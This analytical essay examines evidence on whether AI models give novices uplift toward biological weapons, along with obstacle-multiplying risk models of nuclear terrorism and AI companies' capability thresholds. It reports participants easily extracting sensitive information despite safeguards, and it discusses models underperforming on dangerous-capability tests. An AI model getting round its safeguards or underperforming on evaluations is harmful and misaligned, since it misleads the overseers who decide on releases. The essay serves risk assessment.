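| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without AI and four with it. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

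The best evidence that AI helped came from the cell-growing task, though the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. In that group, 80 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the greater chance that one would look significant by luck, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

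### What the null result excludes

The researchers had expected far more people to finish than did. They assumed that 18.8 per cent would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, so they needed about 75 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. When few people succeed in either group, a trial of the same size can detect only a much larger relative improvement.

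A standard formula gives the number of people, n, that each group needs for 80 per cent power:

n = [1.645 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with it, and p̄ is the average of the two. The researchers tested only for an improvement, so 1.645 sets the chance of a false positive at 5 per cent, and 0.842 sets the power at 80 per cent. With p₁ at 6.6 per cent and p₂ at 20 per cent, n comes to 78, almost exactly the size of the groups. AI would therefore have had to triple the success rate, to about 20 per cent, for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The exact test the researchers used for small numbers is stricter and raises the required rate to about 21 per cent, and a test for a change in either direction would raise it to about 22 per cent.

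The table shows how often that exact test would have detected various improvements on a baseline of 6.6 per cent, and whether each is compatible with the trial's results.

| True success rate with AI | Increase | Chance of detecting it | Compatible with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1.5 times the baseline) | 3.3 points | about 11% | Yes |
| 13% (2 times) | 6.6 points | about 29% | Yes, narrowly |
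| 20% (3 times) | 13 points | about 73% | No |
| 26% (4 times) | 20 points | about 94% | No |

The researchers' own figures are more favourable. They calculated that the study had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would mean a success rate of about 17 per cent.

The last column of the table uses the confidence intervals, which depend on the trial's results as well as its size. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The data therefore rule out, at the 95 per cent level, an increase of more than about seven points. This excludes both the 21.6-point increase that the researchers had planned for and the 15-point increase that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted, from 12 per cent without AI to 27 per cent with it.

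The interval for the ratio excludes anything above 2.62. The baseline of 6.6 per cent is uncertain too, and a high ratio fits the data best if the true baseline is lower, in which case the increase in percentage points is smaller. Multiplying 2.62 by 6.6 per cent therefore doesn't show that a success rate of 17 per cent is compatible with the data.

"Rule out" is also a strong phrase for a trial with nine successes. If we allow for the uncertain baseline, the data are about 2.6 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the success rate, and about seven times as likely as if it tripled it. Both factors are well below the 55 that the official in the $100 billion example needed. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, and about 8,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting an increase of one percentage point.

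### Signs of a smaller benefit

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned analysis, but it uses far more of the evidence.

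The researchers also split four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. These comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so they are weaker evidence than 22 separate results would be. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of benefit between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

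Getting further matters more if the people who did so would have finished with more time than if they had reached an obstacle that AI doesn't help with. Assembling DNA may have been such an obstacle, since AI models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for it. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

### Large gains at the computer

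Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

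The AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. Most of the problem sets were multiple-choice or short-answer questions, so a novice who copied the model's answers would have scored well without learning anything. A high score therefore shows mainly that the model's answers were correct and the novice trusted them. Some participants also found a few of the questions online, and the researchers could not be sure that nobody in the internet group had secretly used AI, though the group's members had little reason to.

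Writing a laboratory procedure is closer to what an attacker would have to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked people without a scientific background to write one for recreating a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but a 4.7-fold increase in odds can be a much smaller increase in probability. If 20 per cent of people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, it would raise the figure to 54 per cent, less than three times as many. AISI scored the procedures with a ten-point marking scheme and had a selection tested in a laboratory, but the writers didn't have to carry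 them out.

Anthropic's planning trial of May 2025 also found a large effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the company's model Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, 2.53 times as high as the 25 per cent scored by those with only the internet. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards. The groups were very small, with about eight to ten people each. The ratio of scores also doesn't show how much more likely the plans were to work, because one serious mistake can ruin an otherwise good plan. After an earlier trial, Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes serious enough to make it fail.

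The planning task in the small trial of Beam was too hard for almost all of the novices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives average scores of 0.4 for the ten who used Beam and 6.6 for the ten who used its rival, Kimi K3. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero, so both medians were zero. A test on which almost everyone scores zero can't distinguish a useless model from one that helps people a good deal but not quite enough to score any points.

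One person using Kimi scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. The developers treated this score as an outlier that made the averages unreliable. That makes sense for estimating how much the typical novice gains, but a catastrophe needs only one successful attacker, so the exceptional participant may matter more than the median one. One high scorer in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 800 to one in four. A second trial with more people would have been the natural way to estimate that rate more precisely.

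### Other laboratory evidence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure using harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had an AI model completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about 26 per cent of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates don't measure what the volunteers could have done by themselves.

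The researchers learned more from watching the volunteers. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A later model without video made fewer such mistakes, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. The researchers concluded that studies like theirs should stop aiming for statistical significance and record in detail where people succeed and fail. Such records can show how AI helps and which step a better model might help with next, but not how many more people would succeed, which anyone estimating the danger needs to know.

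The Los Alamos team also recommended choosing a task that hardly anyone can finish without AI, so that there is room for improvement. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, but hardly anyone could finish it with AI either. Researchers can't easily predict how difficult a task will be for novices. Active Site had run a pilot and consulted experts, but still overestimated how many people would complete the core sequence and underestimated how many would grow cells.

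AISI has run its own laboratory studies. According to its report, as quoted by Transformer, "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to AI ("wet lab" means work with real biological materials). By this account, novices don't always fail, but measuring uplift requires the success rate of a similar group without AI. Five of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with only the internet. AISI said it aimed to release more of its results.

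### Why the results differ

This is partly because an AI model can do most of a computer task itself but none of the physical work in a laboratory. It can describe what healthy cells look like, but the novice has to look down the microscope and decide whether the cells are healthy. Scale AI, which ran the computer study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, similarly explained that participants would still have had to turn their knowledge into real-world action.

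Test questions also leave out part of what a novice must do, because an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right technical terms. Someone whose experiment has just failed may not know which detail matters, so they may ask the model a poor question, get a poor answer and not notice. One of the Active Site researchers recalls, in an essay published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Participants in the Active Site trial had access to o3, but this did not give them the skills of a virologist.

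Participants may also have made too little use of the models. Some hardly used theirs, and 40 per cent never uploaded a picture. However, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task on which enough people succeeded for the researchers to check. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it somewhat less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

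The laboratory and computer results disagree less than their main findings suggest, because some of the difference comes from how researchers scored participants. The planning and question-answering studies usually gave marks for partial success, and a few more marks per person can produce a large and statistically clear gain. Active Site's main measure counted only people who completed three difficult tasks. When its researchers gave credit for partial progress, they also saw signs of a benefit, though a smaller one.

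### How these experiments differ from an attack

All of these studies are substitutes for an experiment that nobody can ethically run. The laboratory tasks had to be harmless, and the researchers supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. An attacker would also have to combine the separate steps into one project. Active Site's researchers warn that their results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. The 6.6 per cent success rate without AI is therefore probably higher than the rate for similar novices attempting a real weapon. It's less clear whether the trial overstates or understates how much AI helps, because it left out stages, such as finding suppliers, where AI might be more or less useful.

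The participants were also unlike most attackers. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for staying to the end, and had no personal reason to persist after repeated failures, as people like Anders Breivik do. They also worked alone, whereas an organised group could divide the tasks according to skill. On the other hand, they were an able group, scoring about 115 on a reasoning test with an average of 100, and those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells.

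Experts may gain more than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', though neither gain was statistically significant. A laboratory trial with novices can't show how much AI would help a trained microbiologist, and Chan and colleagues note that the uplift may depend on how much the user already knows.

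Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but weapons programmes can take years. Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for years, and the scientists who joined the Soviet virus laboratory needed about five years to learn the work. A trial with a fixed deadline could overstate AI's effect on who eventually succeeds if AI mainly helps people work faster. If AI mainly keeps people from giving up, its effect might keep growing after the trial ends.

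The models go out of date before the results appear. Active Site's participants used models from the middle of 2025 and got OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. By the time the paper came out, all three companies had released newer models. In September 2026 AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra. Chan and colleagues report that a model can also become more capable when developers connect it to software that lets it search databases or check its own work. METR argues for more studies of this depth but acknowledges that they often don't fit companies' release schedules.

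A null result for an old model is weak evidence about a new one, which may be more capable. A positive result usually remains relevant because new models are seldom worse at the same task. If a 2025 trial had clearly shown that AI helped novices, it would be reasonable to suspect that AI still does, even without repeating the trial.

### Two readings of the same trial

Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can make a good case from the Active Site trial. Participants in the AI group had the best public models of the time with the safety filters off, as well as training, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, but they were no more likely to complete the core sequence than those without AI. Experts had forecast that AI would more than double the success rate. Participants also found YouTube more useful than the AI, although test scores had suggested that AI would give a novice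 something like an expert adviser. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

A more worried reader can point out that the trial would probably have missed a doubling, and that the results on individual tasks and intermediate steps lean towards a benefit. Active Site says it deliberately made the conditions very challenging, and it sees signs that AI modestly improved people's laboratory work. The models are now old and the participants were still learning to use them, so a modest improvement could be an early stage of a larger one.

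These readings are compatible because they concern different sizes of effect. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple novices' chances of completing this sequence in eight weeks, but poor evidence that they gave no help. The pooled estimate of 1.4 is a better single guess than either zero uplift or the fourfold gain in the computer study.

For the claim that novices can't do such work at all, the five people who completed the core sequence using only the internet matter more than the comparison between the groups. The success rate in the internet-only group was 6.6 per cent, with an interval of about 3 to 15 per cent. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that AI adds little also has to accept this figure, which means that some novices completed harmless versions of the tasks despite their lack of training. If ten such novices worked separately, there would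 be about an even chance that at least one would finish.

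## Risk models that multiply obstacles

A novice who can complete a set of laboratory tasks has cleared only some of the obstacles to an attack. They would also have to obtain materials, avoid arrest and use the weapon successfully. Some analysts estimate the chance of clearing each obstacle and multiply the results. If an attack takes n steps, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

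Here p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ is the chance of completing the second for a group that has completed the first, and so on. A plan with three steps that each work half the time succeeds one time in eight. The formula is always correct if the probabilities are defined this way, so mistakes come from the numbers people put into it, especially when they estimate p₂ for an average group and forget that only unusual groups complete the first step.

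### Mueller's twenty obstacles

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, used this reasoning to argue that terrorists are extremely unlikely to get a nuclear bomb. He made the case in his book *Atomic Obsession* (2009) and in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, a 2010 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The article examines the route that most experts consider most likely, in which terrorists build a bomb themselves from stolen fissile material. They would have to corrupt insiders, smuggle the material, recruit specialists without arousing suspicion, build the bomb in secret and get it to the target. Mueller argued that a group would have to succeed at all of these tasks, even if each is "not impossible", as people who warn about nuclear terrorism often say.

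He counted 20 obstacles. If terrorists had a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each one, which he considered heavily biased in their favour, an attempt would succeed less than one time in a million. If they had a one-in-three chance at each, which he thought somewhat more realistic, it would succeed less than one time in three billion. His arithmetic is right, but small changes in the chance at each obstacle change the result enormously.

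| Chance at each of 20 obstacles | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in six attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 580 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 175,000 |
| 75% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 12% | 54% |
| 95% | 36% | 93% |

If each of twenty obstacles has a 50 per cent chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming them all is about one in a million, even though 50 per cent sounds generous for a single obstacle. The number of obstacles is also partly the choice of the analyst, who can count building the bomb as one obstacle or divide it into ten. At 50 per cent per obstacle, dividing it lowers the estimated chance of building the bomb from one in two to about one in 1,000, although the task is the same.

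Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, objected that the list includes steps that shouldn't be counted. A group would have to complete some of them before it could try to get material, so any group that makes an attempt has already completed them. Other steps are unnecessary, such as placing a technically skilled team in the target country in advance. Each 50 per cent step that Allison removes doubles the chance of success, so removing five would raise it to about one in 33,000. He would have to remove 16 of the 20 to raise it to 6 per cent, so this objection alone can't justify his much higher estimates.

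### Bunn's model of many attempts

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, supposed that two groups in the world were capable enough to have some hope of success, and that each had a 30 per cent chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one. That comes to six attempts in ten years. Each attempt takes one of four routes.

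| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20 per cent chance of getting the material. Bunn gave the group a 40 per cent chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70 per cent chance of then delivering and exploding it. An attempt therefore succeeds 5.6 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7), and the chance of at least one success in ten years is

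1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ = 0.29

Bunn offered these values as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. Halving both the chance of getting material and the chance of building a bomb would reduce the ten-year risk to 8 per cent. He said his 29 per cent matched the average answer in Senator Lugar's survey by coincidence. Allison later cited the two figures together in support of his own view, but a coincidental match between an illustrative calculation and an opinion poll doesn't corroborate either.

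Bunn's article also contains a calculation error. He considered a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40 per cent, and reported that the ten-year risk would fall to 9.4 per cent. He had applied the 40 per cent cut to the yearly risk of 3.4 per cent instead of the 5.6 per cent chance of success per attempt. The correct figure is about 15 per cent, so the policy would halve the risk rather than cut it to a third.

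Comparing estimates in different units can exaggerate the gap between Mueller and the people he criticises. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, say that experts' estimates of the annual probability of an attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. But the lower figure is Mueller's estimate per attempt, and the higher is Allison's forecast for a whole decade. Per attempt, Mueller's more generous estimate is one in a million and Bunn's is about one in 18, or 5.6 per cent. That gap is still very large, but it corresponds to a modest disagreement about each obstacle. A group with an 87 per cent chance at each of Mueller's 20 obstacles would have Bunn's chance of clearing them all.

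### Why obstacles are not coin tosses

The same money, patience and skill help with many obstacles, so a group that clears one is more likely than average to clear the next. Suppose that one group in 100 has a 90 per cent chance of clearing each of the 20 obstacles, and that the rest have slightly less than a 50 per cent chance at each. The average chance at any single obstacle is still 50 per cent, but a group picked at random would clear all 20 about one time in 800. That is more than a thousand times as often as Mueller's figure implies, and nearly all the successes would come from the more capable groups.

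Ability at one task doesn't always carry over to another. Michael Levi, who wrote the book *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), criticised people who assume that terrorists who get hold of fissile material will then master the science and engineering too, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*. Success can also make the next step harder, because a theft that guards notice starts a chase. (Allison replies that in 18 documented cases of trafficking, nobody had reported the material missing before the authorities seized it.)

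Attackers may also deliberately make several defences fail together. Bunn (2020), in *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it*, says that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, will try to find the site least able to withstand an attack and to make the main safety system and its backup fail at once.

Mueller's figure also allows only one try at each obstacle. If a group that fails can try once more, its chance at each obstacle rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and its overall chance rises from one in a million to about one in 315. With up to three tries at each obstacle, its overall chance is 6.9 per cent, slightly higher than in Bunn's example. Assuming that the group can try again overstates its chances where failure means arrest or betrayal, as it does for several of Mueller's obstacles. The assumption is more realistic for technical problems, where a failed attempt loses only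 time and money.

Choosing between routes helps attackers too. The groups in Bunn's example don't always take the best route. If they always chose theft with an insider's help, the ten-year risk would be 41 per cent. Mueller considered other routes, such as a gift from a friendly state or the theft of a finished bomb, but he thought them even less promising, so including them would hardly change his total.

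### What defenders gain from a long chain

Levi pointed out that within a single nuclear plot, the plotters have to succeed at every stage, while the defenders need to stop them at only one. The reverse holds over a long series of plots. After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it declared that it had to be lucky only once, while its enemies would have to be lucky always.

Because the chances multiply, several mediocre defences can greatly reduce a group's chance of success. If a group has a 90 per cent chance at each of 20 obstacles, lowering every chance to 85 per cent cuts its overall chance from 12 to 4 per cent. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of Levi's book, cites American estimates that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had only a 35 to 70 per cent chance of arriving. Smugglers who send many loads can tolerate those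 losses, but terrorists with a single small supply of fissile material might not be able to. Many terrorist groups avoid operations that are likely to fail, so an imperfect defence may also discourage them from trying.

These benefits shrink when defences fail together. A single corrupt insider might defeat the guards, the alarms and the records. Potter adds that Murphy's law applies to governments too, and that bad policy can strengthen terrorists.

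In a 2007 debate with Allison, Levi suspected that the exact probability didn't matter much, since even a small chance of catastrophe was worth worrying about. Allison largely agreed, and Lewis, in *More Nuclear Terrorism*, wondered what they were arguing about. The exact figure does matter in the dispute with Mueller, whose estimates are low enough to affect whether precautions are worthwhile.

### A model of lone attackers

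Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit organisation GovAI, built a model of the same kind for biological attacks. It covers individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and who start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model has six parameters:

- the number of people of a given type, such as biologists with doctorates or science graduates;
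- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share whom the authorities or other safeguards would stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic (about 20 per cent); and
- the number of people an epidemic might kill (about 2.5 million).

Righetti considered future AI systems that cross two thresholds. The first is enabling an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, as measured in a randomised trial. The second is helping people write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory. He estimated that crossing both, with no new safeguards, would raise the chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 to about 1 per cent a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models had not crossed the first threshold, since its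 results rule out a gain of more than about seven percentage points on a harmless set of tasks.

The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent interval is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without the AI advances and 0.15 to 13 per cent with them. Much of the uncertainty is about quantities that affect both estimates, such as how many trained biologists would want to attack, so if one estimate is too low, the other probably is too. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that the advances might make no difference.

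Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1 per cent a year, rising to 0.6 per cent. This is some reassurance that Righetti's figures aren't outliers, but the reviewers had read his analysis and may have stayed close to his numbers.

The 0.15 per cent is low because Righetti assumes that hardly any of the people able to make such a weapon would want to, so it does not show that the weapon is too hard to make. He estimates that about 89,000 people could already engineer a dangerous virus (with an interval from 23,000 to 405,000). He puts the share of trained biologists who would try in a given year at about three in ten million, and the shares for other people lower still.

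The assumptions about intent also affect how much AI raises the risk. In the model, crossing both thresholds multiplies the number of capable people by eleven but the risk by only seven, because the newcomers are less likely to try than trained biologists. Righetti also assumes that the share of people without a biology doctorate who try would double. Without that doubling, the risk would rise to only about 0.6 per cent.

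### A larger survey of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters the broader question of how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

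If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, we will learn almost nothing about which figure was better, since both make one very unlikely. However, the Forecasting Research Institute has checked a related set of forecasts, from a separate survey in which people predicted the results of the Active Site trial. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most respondents had expected AI to help more than it did, and that the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After learning the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

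One bad forecast about a trial is a reason to doubt the inference from test scores to risk, though it doesn't discredit the experts' view of epidemics. Since o3's high score on virology questions didn't carry over to Active Site's novices, an AI model that passed the test in the survey might raise the risk by much less than a factor of five.

### When hardly anyone has tried

Bunn knew of three to six attempts by terrorists to acquire a nuclear weapon or the material for one in the fifteen years before his article, none of which led to a bomb. If each attempt had the 5.6 per cent chance of success in his example, six failures in a row would happen 71 per cent of the time. If Mueller's one in a million is right, six failures would be almost certain. They therefore favour Mueller's estimate by a factor of only 1.4. The official in the $100 billion example needed a factor of 55, which would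 take about 70 failures. Years without an attempt add nothing to this evidence, because nobody's ability was tested.

Mueller also argues that terrorists have shown little interest in nuclear weapons. He cites information from a computer al-Qaeda left behind in Afghanistan in 2001, which indicated that the group had set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly for crude chemical work. Allison answers that Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, and that the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks found that al-Qaeda had sought nuclear weapons for at least ten years. Both may be right, since a group can want a weapon and spend very little on it. But even if Mueller is right about intent, he has shown only that an attack is unlikely, not that a group that tried to build a weapon would fail.

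He does suggest that terrorists' lack of interest in nuclear weapons may be indirect evidence of difficulty, because they may have looked into them and concluded that the effort would probably fail. That evidence is only as reliable as the terrorists' judgement, and they might simply prefer weapons they know. Bunn gives an example of how hard it is to infer difficulty from inaction. In 2006 the security at some research reactors was so weak that terrorists could have overcome it with abilities they had already shown elsewhere, yet there was no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site from outside to steal material. He thought they might not have felt ready to build a bomb, or might not have known which sites had material, which would not be evidence that a bomb is hard to make.

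Intent can also change. In 1975 the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins wrote that terrorists seemed to want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". By 2006 he thought that many of them wanted both. Intent also depends partly on difficulty, because a group is more likely to attempt something it expects to work. When Bunn modelled better security at nuclear sites, he assumed it would reduce both the number of attempts and their chance of success. A tool that made a weapon easier to build would increase both, so an estimate of the tool's effect that keeps the number of attempts fixed will understate the danger.

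### Finding the assumption behind a dismissal

Downes and Hobbs think any numerical estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism is misleading, because there is no adequate record to base one on. They would use models to find out where experts disagree and what to study next. Bunn's 2020 lecture shows how this can work. He ran his model with pessimistic and then optimistic figures and got ten-year risks of 27 per cent and 0.78 per cent. The pessimistic version has six times as many attempts, about twice the chance of getting material, and 3.5 times the chance of building and delivering a bomb. The largest single difference is therefore in how often terrorists will try, which does not affect whether they can succeed.

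The same method can test claims that the threat is negligible. Mueller writes in his book that there is probably no true black market in nuclear materials. If we therefore set the chance of success on that route to zero, the ten-year risk in Bunn's original example falls from 29 to 21 per cent, so being right about the black market is not nearly enough to show that the threat is negligible. To lower the chance per attempt to one in a million while keeping Bunn's other figures, we would have to believe that a group that already had the material had only about a 1 in 150,000 chance of building a working bomb.

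Mueller's evidence on that point is expert opinion. Stephen Younger, a former head of nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, called the idea that an isolated terrorist group could make a bomb "farfetched at best". Allison cites equally qualified people who think it would be easy. He also reports that the three American weapons laboratories told Joe Biden, then a senator, that they could make a crude device if they had the material, and that they built one from commercially available components. The laboratories employ some of the most skilled bomb designers in the world, so their success is weak evidence that terrorists could do the same. But Younger's "farfetched" is a much weaker claim than a probability of one in 150,000.

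Mueller claims only that some risks are low enough to accept, not that precautions against nuclear terrorism are unnecessary. He suggests that one in a million per attempt might be low enough, but that depends on what the precautions cost. Bunn put the loss from an attack at $4 trillion. If precautions cost $100 million over a decade and would avert half of that loss, they are worth having when the ten-year risk is above one in 20,000. With six attempts and 20 independent obstacles, the risk reaches that level when the chance of overcoming each obstacle is about 56 per cent. The precautions are therefore worth buying at 60 per cent but not at Mueller's 50 per cent, and nobody can estimate a terrorist's chance of bribing a guard or recruiting a metallurgist that precisely.

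## How AI companies decide that a threshold has not been crossed

Before AI companies release a new model, they have to decide whether it would help somebody make a catastrophic weapon, but they can't estimate an attacker's chances precisely. Several therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its first thresholds in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). A judgement that a model is below a threshold is close to an infeasibility claim, because it means that using the model wouldn't bring certain people much closer to making a certain kind of weapon.

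### Safeguards before proof

In 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. This put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. Anthropic decided that it had met this burden for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could not rule out dangerous uplift from Claude Opus 4, according to its *System card* (2025), and in May 2025 it released that model with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic said that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, and that it might relax them if later tests showed that it didn't.

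Under ASL-3, small AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers, and block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security controls also make it harder to steal the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so that staff would have time to notice a thief copying the model's very large files. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

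The classifiers covered a narrow class of requests, so they caused ordinary users little inconvenience. Even a modest chance that Opus 4 was dangerous could therefore justify them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. Its framework that year had a "High" level for models that could give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, and a "Critical" level that included models able to help experts develop highly dangerous new ones. OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had set alert thresholds below its main ones, to warn it before a model reached them. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons of this kind. All three companies acted before they had proof of danger, but none said how probable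 the danger had to be.

### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 Anthropic had found that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough for a strong argument that it was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

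Passing a test becomes weaker evidence that a model is dangerous as more harmless models pass it. Suppose 99 per cent of dangerous models would pass a certain test. If 10 per cent of harmless models would also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about 10. If 90 per cent of them would, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic kept the safeguards on its own models, but admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act. These positions are consistent because rules for a whole industry cost far more than one company's classifiers, so they need stronger evidence. In its revised policy, Anthropic separated what it planned to do alone from what it recommended for everyone. It also promised to publish a report on the overall risk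 from its models every three to six months.

### What a test score is worth

The best-known of the quick tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed with the Center for AI Safety. It asks questions, many with images, about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists scored 22 per cent on average. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 56 per cent, according to the company's system card (the testing report that accompanies a model).

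A model's high score doesn't show that a novice could ask it the right questions or put its answers into practice, as the Active Site trial illustrated with OpenAI's o3.

Small differences between scores mean even less. In September 2026 Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, and the update reversed the order of two models although neither had changed. Mythos 5's score rose from 56 to 59 per cent, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 59 to 55 per cent.

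A low score is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard enough to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. They have to give the model suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time, and stop it from refusing. Suppose 80 per cent of harmless models would fail a test and only 1 per cent of dangerous ones would. A harmless model is then 80 times as likely to fail as a dangerous one. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that poor elicitation would make any model fail, it is only about 4 times as likely. Repeating the test with the same poor instructions doesn't correct for this.

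Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long task about designing a way to acquire a dangerous virus, below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks, and didn't believe it was less able than the earlier models.

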